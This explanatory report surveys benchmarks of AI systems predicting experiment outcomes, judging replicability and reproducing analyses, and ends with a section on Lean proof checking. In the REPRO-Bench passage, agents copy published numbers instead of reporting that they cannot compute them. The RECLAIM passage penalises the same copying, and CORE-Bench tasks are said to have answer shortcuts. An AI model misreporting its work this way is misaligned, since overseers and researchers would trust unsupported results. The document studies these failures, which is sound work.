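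GPT-5.4 correctly predicted whether an advance would happen by a given date only 49.1 per cent of the time, while always answering "no" would have scored 57 per cent. In one case it rejected a real finding about opioid drugs in mice, partly because such a specific result seemed unlikely to appear in time. It then accepted a false version, in which the drugs did not strengthen or prolong the pain relief from opioids.

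### Knowing which predictions to trust

*SciPredict*, published in April 2026, tests whether models can predict the outcome of an experiment without seeing the paper's result. Its 405 questions come from physics, chemistry and biology papers that appeared after March 2025. Each question describes the set-up and the measurements. The answer is a choice between options, a short written response or a number, which has to fall within a range that experts set. Fifteen models answered without web search, so they couldn't look up the papers.

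The models answered 14 to 26 per cent of the questions correctly, while experts answering questions in their own subfields got about 20 per cent. Two-fifths of the questions are multiple choice with three or four options. If each has one correct option, guessing on those and missing all the others would score 10 to 13 per cent, so the weakest models did barely better than guessing. The newest models tested were GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, and models from late 2026 may well score higher.

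The experts and the models differed much more in calibration, which is how closely confidence matches accuracy. Both rated, from 1 to 5, how predictable each outcome was without running the experiment. The experts were right about 5 per cent of the time on outcomes they rated least predictable and about 80 per cent on those they rated most predictable. The models were right about 20 per cent of the time whatever rating they gave. The models' confidence ratings were no better a guide to their accuracy.

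Suppose, to simplify, that an expert makes 100 predictions and rates 20 of the outcomes as predictable and 80 as unpredictable. At the experts' rates, 16 of the 20 and 4 of the 80 would be right, or 20 per cent overall. A laboratory could rely on the first group with some caution and run the other 80 experiments. A model with the same overall accuracy would also make 20 correct predictions, but they would be scattered among the 100, and the laboratory would have to run every experiment to find them.

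The models' accuracy rose with the experts' ratings, so a person could choose which questions to give a model. Giving the models a list of relevant facts compiled by experts raised accuracy by about 3 percentage points on average, even though every model had already learned more than 70 per cent of the listed facts. When the models wrote their own background notes, accuracy usually fell. They seem to have been poor at picking out the relevant facts from what they had learned.

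### Ranking experiments with eight hours to work

*Science Prediction Universe*, from November 2026, tests newer models and gives them far more help. Each agent has up to eight hours, a powerful computer and web access, but is not allowed to look up the study's results. It reads a description of several related experiments and ranks them by outcome, from lowest to highest. One task involves 13 versions of a copper-catalysed reaction that differ only in one additive, and the agent has to rank them by yield. The benchmark has 100 public tasks from 85 recent papers and 16 private tasks based on unpublished laboratory work.

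The score is Spearman's rank correlation, which compares two orderings of the same items:

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

Here n is the number of items, and d is the difference between an item's predicted and measured rank. Suppose four reactions have the following yields, and two programs try to rank them:

| | A | B | C | D | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measured yield | 20% | 35% | 60% | 80% | |
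| Measured rank | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | |
| Program 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 3 | 0.8 |
| Program 2 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 0.4 |

Program 1 swaps C and D, so the squared differences add up to 2 and the score is 1 − 12/60 = 0.8. Program 2 places A too high, so the sum is 6 and the score is 0.4. A perfect ranking scores 1, a fully reversed one scores −1, and random rankings average 0.

Program 2, whose score is also the median on the public tasks, puts four of the six possible pairs in the right order. The agents' median was similar, at 64 per cent of pairs. Small groups are easy to rank well by luck. A random ranking of four items scores 0.8 or more one time in six, so the researchers calculated, for each task, the score that only 5 per cent of random rankings exceed. The table shows eight of the thirteen configurations tested, with average scores adjusted for differences in which tasks each completed.

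| Model | Public tasks scored | Average score | Tasks above the chance threshold | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 44 | 0.478 | 52% | $24.11 |
| GPT-6 Astra, medium effort | 100 | 0.431 | 52% | $9.59 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 99 | 0.424 | 52% | $37.44 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 30 | 0.421 | 47% | $36.42 |
| GPT-6 Astra, maximum effort | 100 | 0.409 | 50% | $65.91 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 97 | 0.393 | 47% | $9.80 |
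| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 95 | 0.296 | 36% | $4.61 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 100 | 0.254 | 36% | $0.22 |

Claude Opus 5.5 has the highest score, but a safety filter for biological risks stopped it on 56 of the 100 tasks, and most of those it completed were in materials science. Among the models that completed every task, GPT-6 Astra scored highest, at 0.431. The differences among the top six could be chance. The gap between them and the other seven, which scored 0.315 or less, is mostly reliable. These scores would probably be higher on randomly chosen experiments, because the researchers chose the public tasks partly for their difficulty.

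No model could have read the results of the 16 private tasks, but twelve of the thirteen configurations still ranked the outcomes better than chance. There are too few of these tasks to compare the models, but the scores depended heavily on what the agent had to predict. Two of the tasks involve simple battery electrolytes, each a lithium salt dissolved in a different solvent. All thirteen configurations ranked the solutions by conductivity almost perfectly, scoring between 0.89 and 0.95. When they ranked solutions of the same kind by the range of voltages each can withstand, they scored between −0.55 and 0.07, so most of the rankings were worse than random.

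Working longer didn't help the agents. The best evidence comes from GPT-6 Astra, which did every public task at two effort settings. At maximum effort it typically took 4.8 times as long and scored 0.022 lower, a difference that could easily be chance. The extra effort is unlikely to have raised the score by more than about 0.03. At maximum effort the agent usually had its first complete ranking about a quarter of the way through, and that ranking was already as good as the one it submitted. Longer runs didn't score noticeably higher across the other models either, but that evidence is weaker because each agent chose how long to work.

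### Why the rankings go wrong

The agents made many of the same mistakes. On average, the rankings from two configurations had a correlation of 0.52 with each other but only 0.33 with the measurements. If their errors were unrelated, the correlation between agents this accurate would be only about 0.1 to 0.2. Agreement between several models is therefore weak evidence that a prediction is right. On one cancer task, the rankings from eleven configurations had a correlation of 0.90 with each other but averaged only 0.27 with the measurements. Combining all the rankings into one still scored 0.08 higher than the average submission, because it cancels errors that only some agents make.

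The agents often assumed that a result rises or falls steadily with a number such as temperature or concentration. About a quarter of their rankings followed such a number almost exactly, compared with 11 per cent of the measured rankings. In one task, the agents ranked a strain sensor's responses at four temperatures. Ten configurations followed the order of the temperatures and scored 0.222 or −0.222. Claude Opus 5.5 modelled the contacts between the grains of the sensor's film and scored 0.978. The assumption might do less harm in an ordinary laboratory, because the benchmark's creators avoided experiments with a simple trend.

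The researchers think the agents failed mainly because they often calculated something that doesn't determine the result. In one task, the agents had to rank eight boron-containing molecules by how efficiently they fluoresce, and every configuration spent at least 4.7 hours on quantum-chemical calculations. Five configurations based their rankings on the ways an excited molecule can lose energy before it emits light, and scored between 0.55 and 0.88. Four based theirs mainly on how strongly the molecule emits light, and scored between −0.50 and 0.17.

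Agents also checked the wrong things. On a task about how tightly molecules bind, DeepSeek's model confirmed that its software could reproduce a known binding position, then reported high confidence in its choice of the weakest binder. It scored −0.6, while four other configurations scored 0.8.

This explanation is plausible, but it rests mainly on a close reading of selected runs. Across all 1,155 scored runs on the public tasks, no type of calculation or way of working was reliably linked to a higher score. We would expect this if the choice of quantity matters more than the method, but it doesn't prove that better choices would fix most of the failures.

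The agents also judged their own rankings poorly. In 63 reports, an agent stated the score it expected. The median expected score was 0.61, while the median actual score was 0.49. Agents that expected higher scores did hardly any better than the others. The calibration problem in *SciPredict* therefore seems to persist in newer models, even when they have hours to check their work.

### Will an AI research idea work?

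Machine learning is a convenient field for testing predictions because a computer can run the experiments. Wen and colleagues gave programs two ideas for the same goal, such as two methods for getting past a model's safety training, and asked which would do better on most benchmarks in a set. They took the ideas and results from conference papers. Each of the 1,585 test pairs included at least one idea published after the training cutoff of their main model, GPT-4.1.

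The models of the time did no better than guessing, even when they could search earlier papers. After Wen and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on 6,000 older pairs, their system was right 77 per cent of the time. They also gave 45 pairs about language processing to 25 researchers. The system got 29 of these right (64.4 per cent), while a majority vote of five researchers on each pair got 22 right (48.9 per cent). With so few pairs, the size of the gap is uncertain.

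Papers usually report that a new method beats an old one, so a program could do well by always choosing the newer idea. Wen and colleagues found that their system was about as accurate when the older idea had won, though it was slightly biased towards longer descriptions. On 33 pairs in which the new idea had never appeared in print, it got 21 right (63.6 per cent). Random guessing would do at least that well about one time in twelve, so this result is encouraging but weak.

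A later paper, *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026), also trains models on past outcomes. Bansal, Pareja and colleagues review this work in *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?* (2026) and say that such training gives the best results for comparing research ideas.

In their own experiment, the researchers tested a harder task, predicting how much an idea will change a program's score. Language models proposed and carried out 288 changes to programs for eight past data science competitions, such as one on predicting taxi fares in New York. For half of the ideas, the researchers asked for a plausible change that would make the score worse, so the results would include failures. Five models then predicted the new score from the existing program, its score and the exact change to its code.

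Bansal and colleagues excluded 19 failed cases and used R² to measure how closely the predictions followed the results. An R² of 1 means a perfect straight-line relationship, and 0 means none. Claude Opus 5.5 did best, with an R² of 0.49, and correctly predicted whether the score would rise or fall for 82 per cent of the ideas. Claude Fable 5.1 had an R² of 0.41, GPT-6 Astra 0.38, GLM-5.3 0.18 and Kimi K3 0.13. Under a simple statistical model, a researcher who ran only the idea that Opus 5.5 ranked highest would get about 70 per cent of the gain from the best idea available.

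The models still made some large mistakes. GPT-6 Astra proposed a tenfold increase in a setting that keeps a dog breed classifier simple, as a change that would make the classifier worse. Opus 5.5 also predicted a large drop in the classifier's score, but the score improved substantially.

Bansal and colleagues conclude that all five models underestimate large changes. When an idea improved the score by 2 units (one unit being the typical spread of results on that task), Opus 5.5 had predicted about 1.2 on average. But any forecaster with incomplete information should be cautious, so its predictions will fall short of the most extreme results. A user sees only the prediction and needs to know how large a change usually follows it. Dividing the R² of 0.49 by the slope of the fitted line, 0.61, gives an average actual improvement of about 0.8 units when Opus 5.5 predicted 1 unit. A user should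 therefore scale its predictions down slightly rather than up.

In this test, more reasoning helped the strongest models. Opus 5.5's R² rose from 0.35 at its lowest reasoning setting to 0.49 at its highest, and GPT-6 Astra's rose from 0.28 to 0.38. Two differences may explain why this seems to conflict with *Science Prediction Universe*. That test compared medium with maximum effort, and its agents had to work out which physical process mattered, whereas here the models could read the code that would produce the result. The tasks here were small, with each run limited to 15 minutes, so the results may not carry over to training a large language model.

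Records of earlier experiments can help a program predict the result of a new one, according to Bansal and colleagues' summary of *Language Models as AI Research World Models* (2026). Even an ideal forecaster would make some errors, because two programmers can implement the same description correctly and still get slightly different scores, as *TasteVal* (2026) points out. Bansal and colleagues tested this by having two models each implement the same 66 ideas. The results were close for 58 of them, so the choice of model to implement an idea explains little of the prediction error on these tasks.

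### Judging an idea before and after someone tries it

People also find it hard to judge an idea before it is tested. For *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) recruited 43 researchers to each carry out one idea about how to prompt language models. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had generated 24 of the ideas and experts had written the other 19. The researchers didn't know which kind they had, and each spent about 100 hours running the experiments and writing a short paper. Other experts had rated the ideas from 1 to 10 before anyone tried them. A new group of reviewers, who also didn't know where the ideas came from, then rated the finished projects.

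| Average rating | Expert ideas: before | Expert ideas: after | AI ideas: before | AI ideas: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.9 | 4.9 | 5.8 | 4.7 |
| Excitement | 4.4 | 4.5 | 5.7 | 3.9 |
| Effectiveness | 4.8 | 4.8 | 6.0 | 4.1 |
| Overall | 4.6 | 4.0 | 5.4 | 3.4 |

The AI ideas were rated higher than the experts' ideas before anyone tried them, but their ratings then fell significantly more on every measure. They ended up slightly lower, although with only 43 projects this difference could be due to chance. In most cases, the ratings before and after were only weakly related. Among the AI ideas, those rated more exciting beforehand even tended to be rated less exciting afterwards.

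The reviewers' comments suggest why. Before the experiments, reviewers often assumed that a method would work and rated how interesting it would be if it did. Afterwards, nearly all of them considered the results, and they noticed missing comparisons and high computing costs. Some AI ideas included impractical studies, such as having native speakers of several languages rate the outputs, and the researchers replaced these with automatic ratings. This happened to only six ideas, and leaving them out didn't change the conclusions. The ideas came from a 2024 model and dealt only with prompting, so the study is a poor guide to ideas from current models. But it is good evidence that a high rating for an untested proposal, even from experts, is a weak predictor of how it will turn out.

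Instead of predicting from the proposal, researchers can start the experiment and stop it early if it looks unpromising. *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 682 real training runs of language models. A forecaster received the settings, the code and the first 20 per cent of a run's progress curve, and had to predict the rest. A score of 0 means the forecast was no better than repeating the last observed value, and 1 means it was perfect.

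The best language model scored 0.66 on smooth curves, only slightly above the 0.62 of a program that simply extends the curve. It scored 0.43 against 0.13 on the noisy curves of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error. About a third of this larger lead came from reading the description and code. Showing the forecaster the records of related runs also reduced the error on smooth curves by 39 per cent. However, Zhao and colleagues found no reliable way to predict which runs would fail, the ones a researcher would most want to stop.

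## Can a program tell whether a published result can be reproduced?

A program can test a published result by predicting, from the paper's text and statistics, whether a new study would find the same thing, or by trying to reproduce the published numbers from the original data. Programs are still poor at predicting replication but much better at repeating an analysis, provided the researchers have shared working code.

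### How often findings replicate

Judging such predictions requires checking them against real replications. A large set comes from SCORE (Systematizing Confidence in Open Research and Evidence), which DARPA started in 2019, several years before SciFy. The New York Times (2026) reports that Adam Russell, the DARPA manager who proposed SCORE, imagined a kind of credit score for science. According to the Center for Open Science's *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026), 865 researchers took part, drawing claims from 3,900 papers published in 62 social and behavioural science journals between 2009 and 2018.

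*Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (Tyner and colleagues, 2026) describes attempts to replicate 274 of these claims, from 164 papers. Counting each paper once, 49 per cent replicated, meaning the new study found a statistically significant effect with the same pattern as the original. The effects were also much smaller, with a median correlation of 0.10 in the replications compared with 0.25 in the original studies. Squaring a correlation gives the share of the variation in one thing that another accounts for, so this share fell from about 6 per cent to 1 per cent.

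Small samples don't explain most of the failures. The typical replication had a 99.6 per cent chance of detecting an effect as large as the original, though a lower chance of detecting a much smaller one. Selection explains some of the decline. The team chose only positive results to replicate, and a study is more likely to get a positive result when chance has exaggerated the effect.

The replication rate also depends on the definition of success, and Tyner and colleagues tried 13 definitions. When the original effect had to fall within the replication's margin of error, 28.6 per cent of papers passed. When they pooled the evidence from both studies, 74.8 per cent passed, but pooling counts the original positive result towards its own confirmation. A replication can also fail because it differs from the original in an important way. For example, if a 2009 study showed people a picture of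 President Obama, it isn't obvious whether a replication today should use Obama or the current president.

### Forecasts by experts and machines

Two SCORE teams collected forecasts from people. According to the University of Melbourne's *Major new grant to investigate credibility of social research claims*, experts in the repliCATS project worked in small groups to investigate a claim, discuss it and estimate the chance that it would replicate, and the team then combined their estimates. The other team, Replication Markets, ran prediction markets, in which people trade contracts that pay out if a claim replicates. A $1 contract trading at 70 cents implies a probability of about 70 per cent. The experts' forecasts were right 76 per cent of the time and the markets' 78 per cent. These figures may slightly overstate accuracy, because they come from the best-performing of several measures for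 each method.

Three more teams built machine systems, called Synthetic Markets, MACROSCORE and A+. Synthetic Markets replaced the human traders with bots. According to slides by Rajtmajer, a user submits a paper, the program extracts a list of features from it, and several markets evaluate those features. *Innovations in machine assessment of replicability* (Rajtmajer, Balaji and colleagues, 2026) describes the other methods the teams used, including models based on features that a person can interpret, reasoning with knowledge graphs (networks of facts and the links between them), and analysis of how a paper's argument fits together.

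DARPA had asked for scores "equal to, or better than, the best current human expert methods", according to Social Science Space (2019). The systems fell well short. Their designers had built them to predict the experts' judgments, and the scores matched the distribution of those judgments modestly well. But when the team compared the scores with the limited number of replications, the scores didn't separate the claims that replicated from those that didn't.

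These two results are compatible. Suppose experts, on average, expect 60 per cent of claims to replicate. A program that gives every claim a score near 60 per cent will come close to the experts' average, but its scores will be useless for identifying which claims will fail.

Earlier results had been more promising. In *Predicting the replicability of social science lab experiments*, Altmejd, Dreber and colleagues (2019) trained statistical models on four replication projects. The models were right 70 per cent of the time in cross-validation (testing on parts of the data held back from training) and 71 per cent of the time on a further project. The difference may be partly because that work covered only laboratory experiments in psychology and economics, while SCORE's claims came from a dozen fields, many of which rely on surveys or government statistics.

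### A public competition

The Center for Open Science then ran the *Predicting Replicability Challenge* (2025), which was open to anyone. Teams received the results of past replications to train on, then estimated the probability that each of a set of new claims would replicate. One of these claims was that people who perceive more conflict between their goals feel more pressed for time. The teams received the sentence reporting this result, some details of the article, the effect size and the p-value of .006.

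The organisers scored the forecasts with the Brier score, which is the average squared error:

Brier score = Σ(p − o)² / N

Here N is the number of claims, and o is 1 if the claim replicated and 0 if it didn't. A lower score is better. A forecast of 0.8 adds 0.04 to the sum if the claim replicates and 0.64 if it doesn't. Forecasting 0.5 for every claim always scores 0.25, so a team that gives 0.8 to a group of claims beats that only if more than 65 per cent of them replicate.

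| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims | 132 | 130 | 41 |
| Claims that replicated | 52% | 55% | 46% |
| Teams that beat 0.25 | 0 of 10 | 15 of 15 | 8 of 15 |
| Gap in replication rate between the highest- and lowest-scored fifths | 4 points | 45 points | 32 points |

A later paper, also called *Predicting Replicability Challenge*, reports that median accuracy rose from 51 per cent in Round 1 to 63 per cent in Round 2. The organisers had released the Round 1 outcomes for training, which probably helped because both rounds used claims from SCORE.

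The claims in Round 3 came from a different project, on health behaviour, and nearly half of the teams did worse than a constant forecast of 0.5. The Center for Open Science's *Predicting Replicability Challenge Round 3 Results* suggests that teams had become used to a higher replication rate. That can explain only a little of the decline, because raising every forecast by 9 percentage points typically adds about 0.01 to a Brier score. Some of the skill in Round 2 may have been specific to SCORE, though 41 claims are too few to be sure. The results for every round also somewhat overstate the teams' skill, because they use each team's best model, chosen after the outcomes were known.

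Scores this weak are still useful for deciding what to replicate first. In Round 3, 29 per cent of the lowest-scored fifth replicated. At that rate, a funder with 100 claims who tested the 20 lowest-scored would find about 14 failures, compared with about 11 from 20 chosen at random. But the scores are not good enough to reject an individual paper. The Center for Open Science's *Predicting Replicability Challenge Round 2 Results* says that models would need to score consistently below 0.20 to be a practical solution.

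### What a predictor learns

Altmejd and colleagues found that the features useful for prediction included the sample size, the size of the effect and whether the claim was about a simple effect or an interaction, in which one factor changes the effect of another. These features describe the quality of the evidence. A barely significant result from a small study is more likely to be a fluke, whatever the subject.

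Such a predictor doesn't need any information about the claim itself. The result about conflicting goals came from about 123 people. If another team had reported the same finding from 2,000 people, a predictor that relies on sample size should give that paper a higher score. This is reasonable if the score measures how far to trust a study. However, a low score is not evidence that the claim is false, because a weak study can report something true.

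Predictors trained on full text can also learn features unrelated to the evidence. Youyou and colleagues trained a model on the text of 388 replicated studies and used it to score more than 14,000 psychology papers. *Replicating replicability modeling of psychology papers*, a critique of that work, found duplicate papers in the training data, which can make a model look more accurate than it is, and a correlation between the model's scores and language style. Style may well be associated with replication, for instance if careful researchers write differently, but authors could then raise a paper's score by rewriting it without improving the study.

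### Rerunning the original code

An agent that repeats an analysis tests the published numbers directly. It first works out which files contain the data and which script produces each table. It then rebuilds the software environment, which is often difficult because an old script may need a package that no longer installs, or open a file in a folder that existed only on the researcher's laptop. Next it runs the script and fixes whatever stops it, ideally without changing the analysis. Finally, it compares its results with the published ones, allowing for rounding and any randomness in the method.

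Agents have become much better at this. CORE-Bench tests them on papers whose code is known to run, and in 2024 the best agent completed 19 per cent of the tasks at the hardest level. Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Life After Benchmark Saturation*, report that an agent using Claude Opus 4.6 completed all 39 tasks in a corrected version, and several other agents missed only one. The original needed correcting because 15 tasks were faulty and 20 had shortcuts, such as an answer the agent could read from a saved file. Agents did almost as well on 19 new tasks, mostly from engineering and physics.

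The software around the model, which gives it tools and instructions, also makes a large difference. GPT-5.4 completed 95 per cent of the tasks with OpenAI's Codex program but 51 per cent with CORE-Agent, the program that Claude Opus 4.6 used for its perfect score. Across repeated runs, five of the agents were right 93 per cent of the time but reported an average confidence of 32 per cent, and their confidence did not help distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

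The best early score on REPRO-Bench, a social science benchmark, was 36.6 per cent. Alizadeh, Mosleh and colleagues (2026), in *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings*, tested newer agents on 221 results from 54 papers. Claude Code, using Claude Opus 4.6, got 93.4 per cent of the results right, including every tested result in 78 per cent of the papers. Codex, using GPT-5.3-Codex, got 62.1 per cent right. It often failed because it couldn't deal with missing packages or file locations specific to one computer. Memorised answers probably don't explain the scores, since both agents did about as well on papers published after their training data ended.

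These benchmarks measure how well agents perform, not how reproducible the literature is, because their creators deliberately chose reproducible results. Alizadeh and colleagues also included ten results that nobody could reproduce from the available files. Both agents recognised all ten as irreproducible. But when they also received the published paper, Claude Code's accuracy on these ten fell to 63 per cent and Codex's to 90 per cent, because the agents tended to copy the number from the paper instead of reporting that they couldn't calculate it. This mistake is dangerous in a checker because it makes an unsupported result look confirmed.

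### Rebuilding the analysis without the code

Many papers don't share enough for others to rerun the analysis. SCORE's researchers found data for only 24 per cent of 600 papers. When they had both data and code, they reproduced 91 per cent of papers at least approximately and 77 per cent precisely. When they had to reconstruct the dataset from public sources, these figures fell to 38 and 11 per cent.

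*Read the Paper, Write the Code* (Kohler, Zollikofer and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents can reproduce results from only the data and a description of the methods. It used 48 economics and political science papers that people had already reproduced. A language model extracted each paper's methods and made blank copies of its results tables. An agent then wrote new code to fill in the tables, without seeing the paper, its results or the original code.

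The three best agents got the direction of an effect right 85 to 91 per cent of the time, compared with 68 per cent for always guessing "positive". Over 80 per cent of the estimates from the best agent, GPT-5.4 with a program called OpenCode, were within 1.96 standard errors of the published value. That margin is generous, because a standard error measures how much an estimate would vary between samples. The agent had the same sample, so a faithful reconstruction should give nearly the same number. Even the strongest agents matched only a little over 40 per cent of the estimates after rounding.

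Vague papers caused many of the differences. One paper, for example, didn't explain how its data recorded political parties. Claude Code used 100 as the code for Democrat, while GPT-5.4 correctly used 200. Kohler and colleagues attribute the largest share of the errors to such gaps, but a language model made these attributions, and people who checked 49 of them agreed with only 33.

Holtdirk, Marcolongo and colleagues (2026), in *Automated reproducibility assessments in the social and behavioral sciences*, gave Claude Opus 4.7 a claim, the paper and the data from each of 180 SCORE studies, and had it write its own analysis. It produced a usable estimate for 169 studies. It reached the same conclusion as the original study in 80 per cent of these, but closely matched the effect size in only 24 per cent. Some mismatches were not errors by the model, because for some studies only data from a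 later replication were available.

For 82 of these studies, the team could compare the model with human analysts. The model reached the original conclusion in 95 per cent of cases and the analysts in 83 per cent. This doesn't show that the model was more accurate, because it was supposed to test the paper's claim, while the analysts may have chosen other defensible methods. The model's estimates also had almost no correlation with the analysts' estimates (0.11). Some of the agreement may also come from the model's access to the paper. Removing the methods section, or supplying only the abstract, hardly changed how often the model matched the published effect, and an abstract usually includes the main finding.

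### Machine learning papers

Reproducing a machine learning paper can mean training a model from scratch. On PaperBench, an early test in which agents had to write all the code themselves, the best agent scored 27 per cent and human experts scored 41 per cent. For *RECLAIM*, Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues (2026) chose in advance one result for agents to reproduce from each of 100 papers from the 2025 NeurIPS conference. One target is an accuracy of 79.42 per cent on a set of satellite images. Claude Sonnet 5 traced each number an agent reported to the run that had produced it, and gave a score of zero if the agent had copied the number from the paper.

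The best agent for each group of results reproduced 41 per cent when the researchers had released code, data and the trained model, 27 per cent when the agent had to train the model, and 15 per cent when it had to write the code. Failed attempts used on average only 29 per cent of their computing time budget, so a lack of computing time was rarely the problem. The most common mistake was to write the whole method without checking any part of it against the paper's numbers.

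These scores probably understate what agents can do in late 2026, because none of the four models tested, which included DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Muse Spark 1.2, came from Anthropic, OpenAI or Google. A failure could also come from a problem with the paper or its files, since even a complete set of files may not produce the published number.

### Checks at conferences

Conference organisers have begun to use agents to check whether results in new papers can be reproduced. *Author-in-the-loop Agentic Reproducibility Auditing for a Machine Learning Conference* (Dong, Zhang and Zheng, 2026) describes a check of 133 tables and figures in 36 papers accepted by the STAI-X 2026 conference. Authors first listed which script produced each result and what might prevent a rerun, such as private data. An agent then tried to reproduce the results, and human reviewers decided which problems to raise.

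The agent failed to reproduce 85 of the 133 results, but it judged that 68 of these failures gave no reason to ask the authors for anything. For example, an experiment might take too long to run. Three of the 48 successful checks still exposed something that needed to be explained or fixed. The reviewers raised 20 issues, including missing code and differences between code and paper. They closed all 20 after the authors responded, although some results were never fully rerun. A failed run is weak evidence against a paper until someone finds out why it failed.

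A much larger effort took place in July and August 2026, when volunteers used coding agents to try to reproduce papers from ICML. Abid reports in *What We Learned by Reproducing 2,200 papers from ICML* that 1,221 people examined 2,226 papers. An automated judge found at least one verified claim in 51 per cent of the papers, and 266 papers were fully reproduced. In 23 per cent, at least one claim was falsified or disputed. Many tests were inconclusive because files were missing or the experiment was too small. The small experiments are unsurprising, since Hugging Face's *Reproducing ICML 2026* (2026) offered participants $20 each in computing credit.

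Some authors confirmed the problems and began corrections, but some of the accusations were wrong. In one case mentioned by Dong and colleagues, the organisers withdrew a finding because the reproduction had compared running times in different units. Separate teams also reached conflicting results on 242 papers.

People therefore still need to be involved, but it is less clear how much an agent helps them. In a small randomised experiment by Nadgir and colleagues, people reproduced papers about twice as fast with an agent. In *AI-assisted teams outperform AI-led teams but not human-only teams*, Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues (2026) found that researchers with AI assistants assessed reproducibility no better than researchers without them. Both results could be true, since the first is about speed and the second about quality.

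### What a successful rerun leaves open

If the original code and data produce the published numbers, the numbers were not mistyped, and the files needed to calculate them exist. Even this holds only if the script does the calculation. Dong and colleagues warn that a script may instead rebuild a table from results the authors saved earlier, without repeating the experiment.

A rerun also repeats any mistake in the code. The ICML volunteers confirmed that padding tokens, the filler symbols that programmers add to make texts equally long, had distorted one evaluation. Running the same code again would give the same distorted score. Invented data would also pass this check if the published analysis matched them.

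Rerunning the analysis also cannot detect a bad design. Suppose the people who thought about conflicting goals also had to fill in a longer questionnaire. The questionnaire, rather than the conflicting goals, could have made them feel pressed for time, but the rerun would still give the same result.

A result may also depend on choices that other analysts would have made differently. SCORE had at least five analysts independently reanalyse the data from each of 100 papers. Only 34 per cent of the reanalyses closely matched the original effect, though 74 per cent reached the same conclusion. A pattern in one sample can also be a fluke that won't appear in new data. SCORE found that its measures of reproducibility, robustness to other methods and replicability were only weakly related, so a successful rerun is a poor guide to whether a finding will replicate.

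## What is established when a computer checks a proof?

When Lean accepts a proof, the formal statement follows from the axioms and definitions that the proof uses. The result covers every case and doesn't depend on a sample, so it gives a kind of assurance that rerunning an experiment or analysis can't. But Lean can't check whether the formal statement means what the paper says. A person has to do that, and also rule out a few ways in which code can look like a complete proof without being one.

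### A theorem in Lean

Leonardo de Moura introduced Lean in 2013 while working at Microsoft. Lean is both a programming language and a proof assistant, so mathematicians write definitions, statements and proofs in the same language. The file below, adapted from an example in de Moura's slides *Lean* (2026), proves that the square of an odd number is odd.

```
import Mathlib

def IsOdd (n : ℕ) : Prop := ∃ k, n = 2 * k + 1

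theorem odd_square (n : ℕ) (h : IsOdd n) : IsOdd (n * n) := by
  obtain ⟨k, hk⟩ := h
  use 2 * k * k + 2 * k
  rw [hk]
  ring
```

The first line loads Mathlib, a library of nearly 300,000 theorems and over 100,000 definitions in 2.5 million lines of code, according to Hales (2026) in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*. A new proof can use any of these theorems without proving them again.

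The second line defines n to be odd if there is a natural number k with n = 2k + 1. The statement of the theorem comes next, up to the symbol `:=`. Its assumption, named h, is that a natural number n is odd, and its conclusion is that n × n is odd too.

The last four lines are the proof. Each is a tactic, which tells Lean how to build part of the proof. The first uses the assumption to get a number k with n = 2k + 1. The second supplies 2k² + 2k as the number that will show n² is odd. The third replaces n with 2k + 1, so the equation left to prove is (2k + 1)² = 2(2k² + 2k) + 1. The last, `ring`, proves this equation by ordinary algebra.

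Tactics can be long programs with bugs of their own, but Lean doesn't rely on them being correct. Lean's *Frequently Asked Questions* explains that Lean runs the tactics to produce a proof object, the whole proof written out in Lean's basic logic. It then passes this object to the kernel, the small core of the program that users have to trust. The kernel checks that each step applies a rule correctly and that the finished object proves exactly the stated theorem. Here it confirms that 2k² + 2k is a natural number and that the proof of the equation works for every k. De Moura's slides also include an incorrect proof for the kernel to catch, which claims that 3 is odd because 3 = 2 × 2 + 1.

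In Lean, an author can write `sorry` in place of an unfinished part of a proof. *The Math Is Haunted*, a beginner's tutorial on overreacted, uses it in place of a proof that 2 = 2. The placeholder is useful for planning a long argument, but later theorems can build on the unfinished one. *Validating a Lean Proof*, in the Lean Language Reference, warns that the editor may still show its ticks beside a theorem that depends on something containing `sorry`.

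The command `#print axioms` reveals such gaps. It goes through everything a theorem depends on and lists the axioms, which are the statements Lean accepts without proof. A missing proof appears in the list as `sorryAx`. A normal theorem uses at most three standard axioms:

- `propext`: two statements that imply each other are equal.
- `Quot.sound`: mathematicians can treat related objects as the same object, as they do with the fractions 1/2 and 2/4.
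- `Classical.choice`: it is possible to pick an element from any collection that has one.

Any other name means that the proof makes an extra assumption. Anyone could "prove" Fermat's Last Theorem in one line by declaring it an axiom, but the command would list that axiom.

A theorem is also only as secure as the logic behind it. Most mathematicians work in set theory with standard axioms called ZFC, whereas Lean uses type theory, in which every object has a type, such as "natural number". In *Reflections on Trusting Lean*, Bresolin and Mamino (2026) cite earlier work showing that Lean's logic is free of contradictions if and only if ZFC extended with infinitely many "strongly inaccessible cardinals" is too. These are infinite sizes so large that ZFC alone can't prove they exist. They also prove that Lean's logic and this extended ZFC have the same theorems about natural numbers and sets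 of natural numbers. A contradiction in Lean's logic would therefore mean there is one in extended ZFC, which few set theorists expect.

### Does the statement match the paper?

Kevin Buzzard, who compiled Anthropic's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, has written a guide to what a reader should check before believing that a theorem is correct because Lean accepted it. The Xena Project's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) asks four questions:

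1. "Does the Lean statement match the informal statement?"
2. "does the code compile?"
3. "does the code prove the theorem as stated?"
4. "does the code exploit a bug in Lean's official kernel?"

Programs can do most of the work for the last three. The first requires somebody who understands both the mathematics and Lean.

Buzzard gives an example of a faulty version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right, in which aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ for all natural numbers a, b, c and n with n ≥ 3. It is false in Lean because Lean counts 0 as a natural number, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean still accepts it as a well-formed statement.

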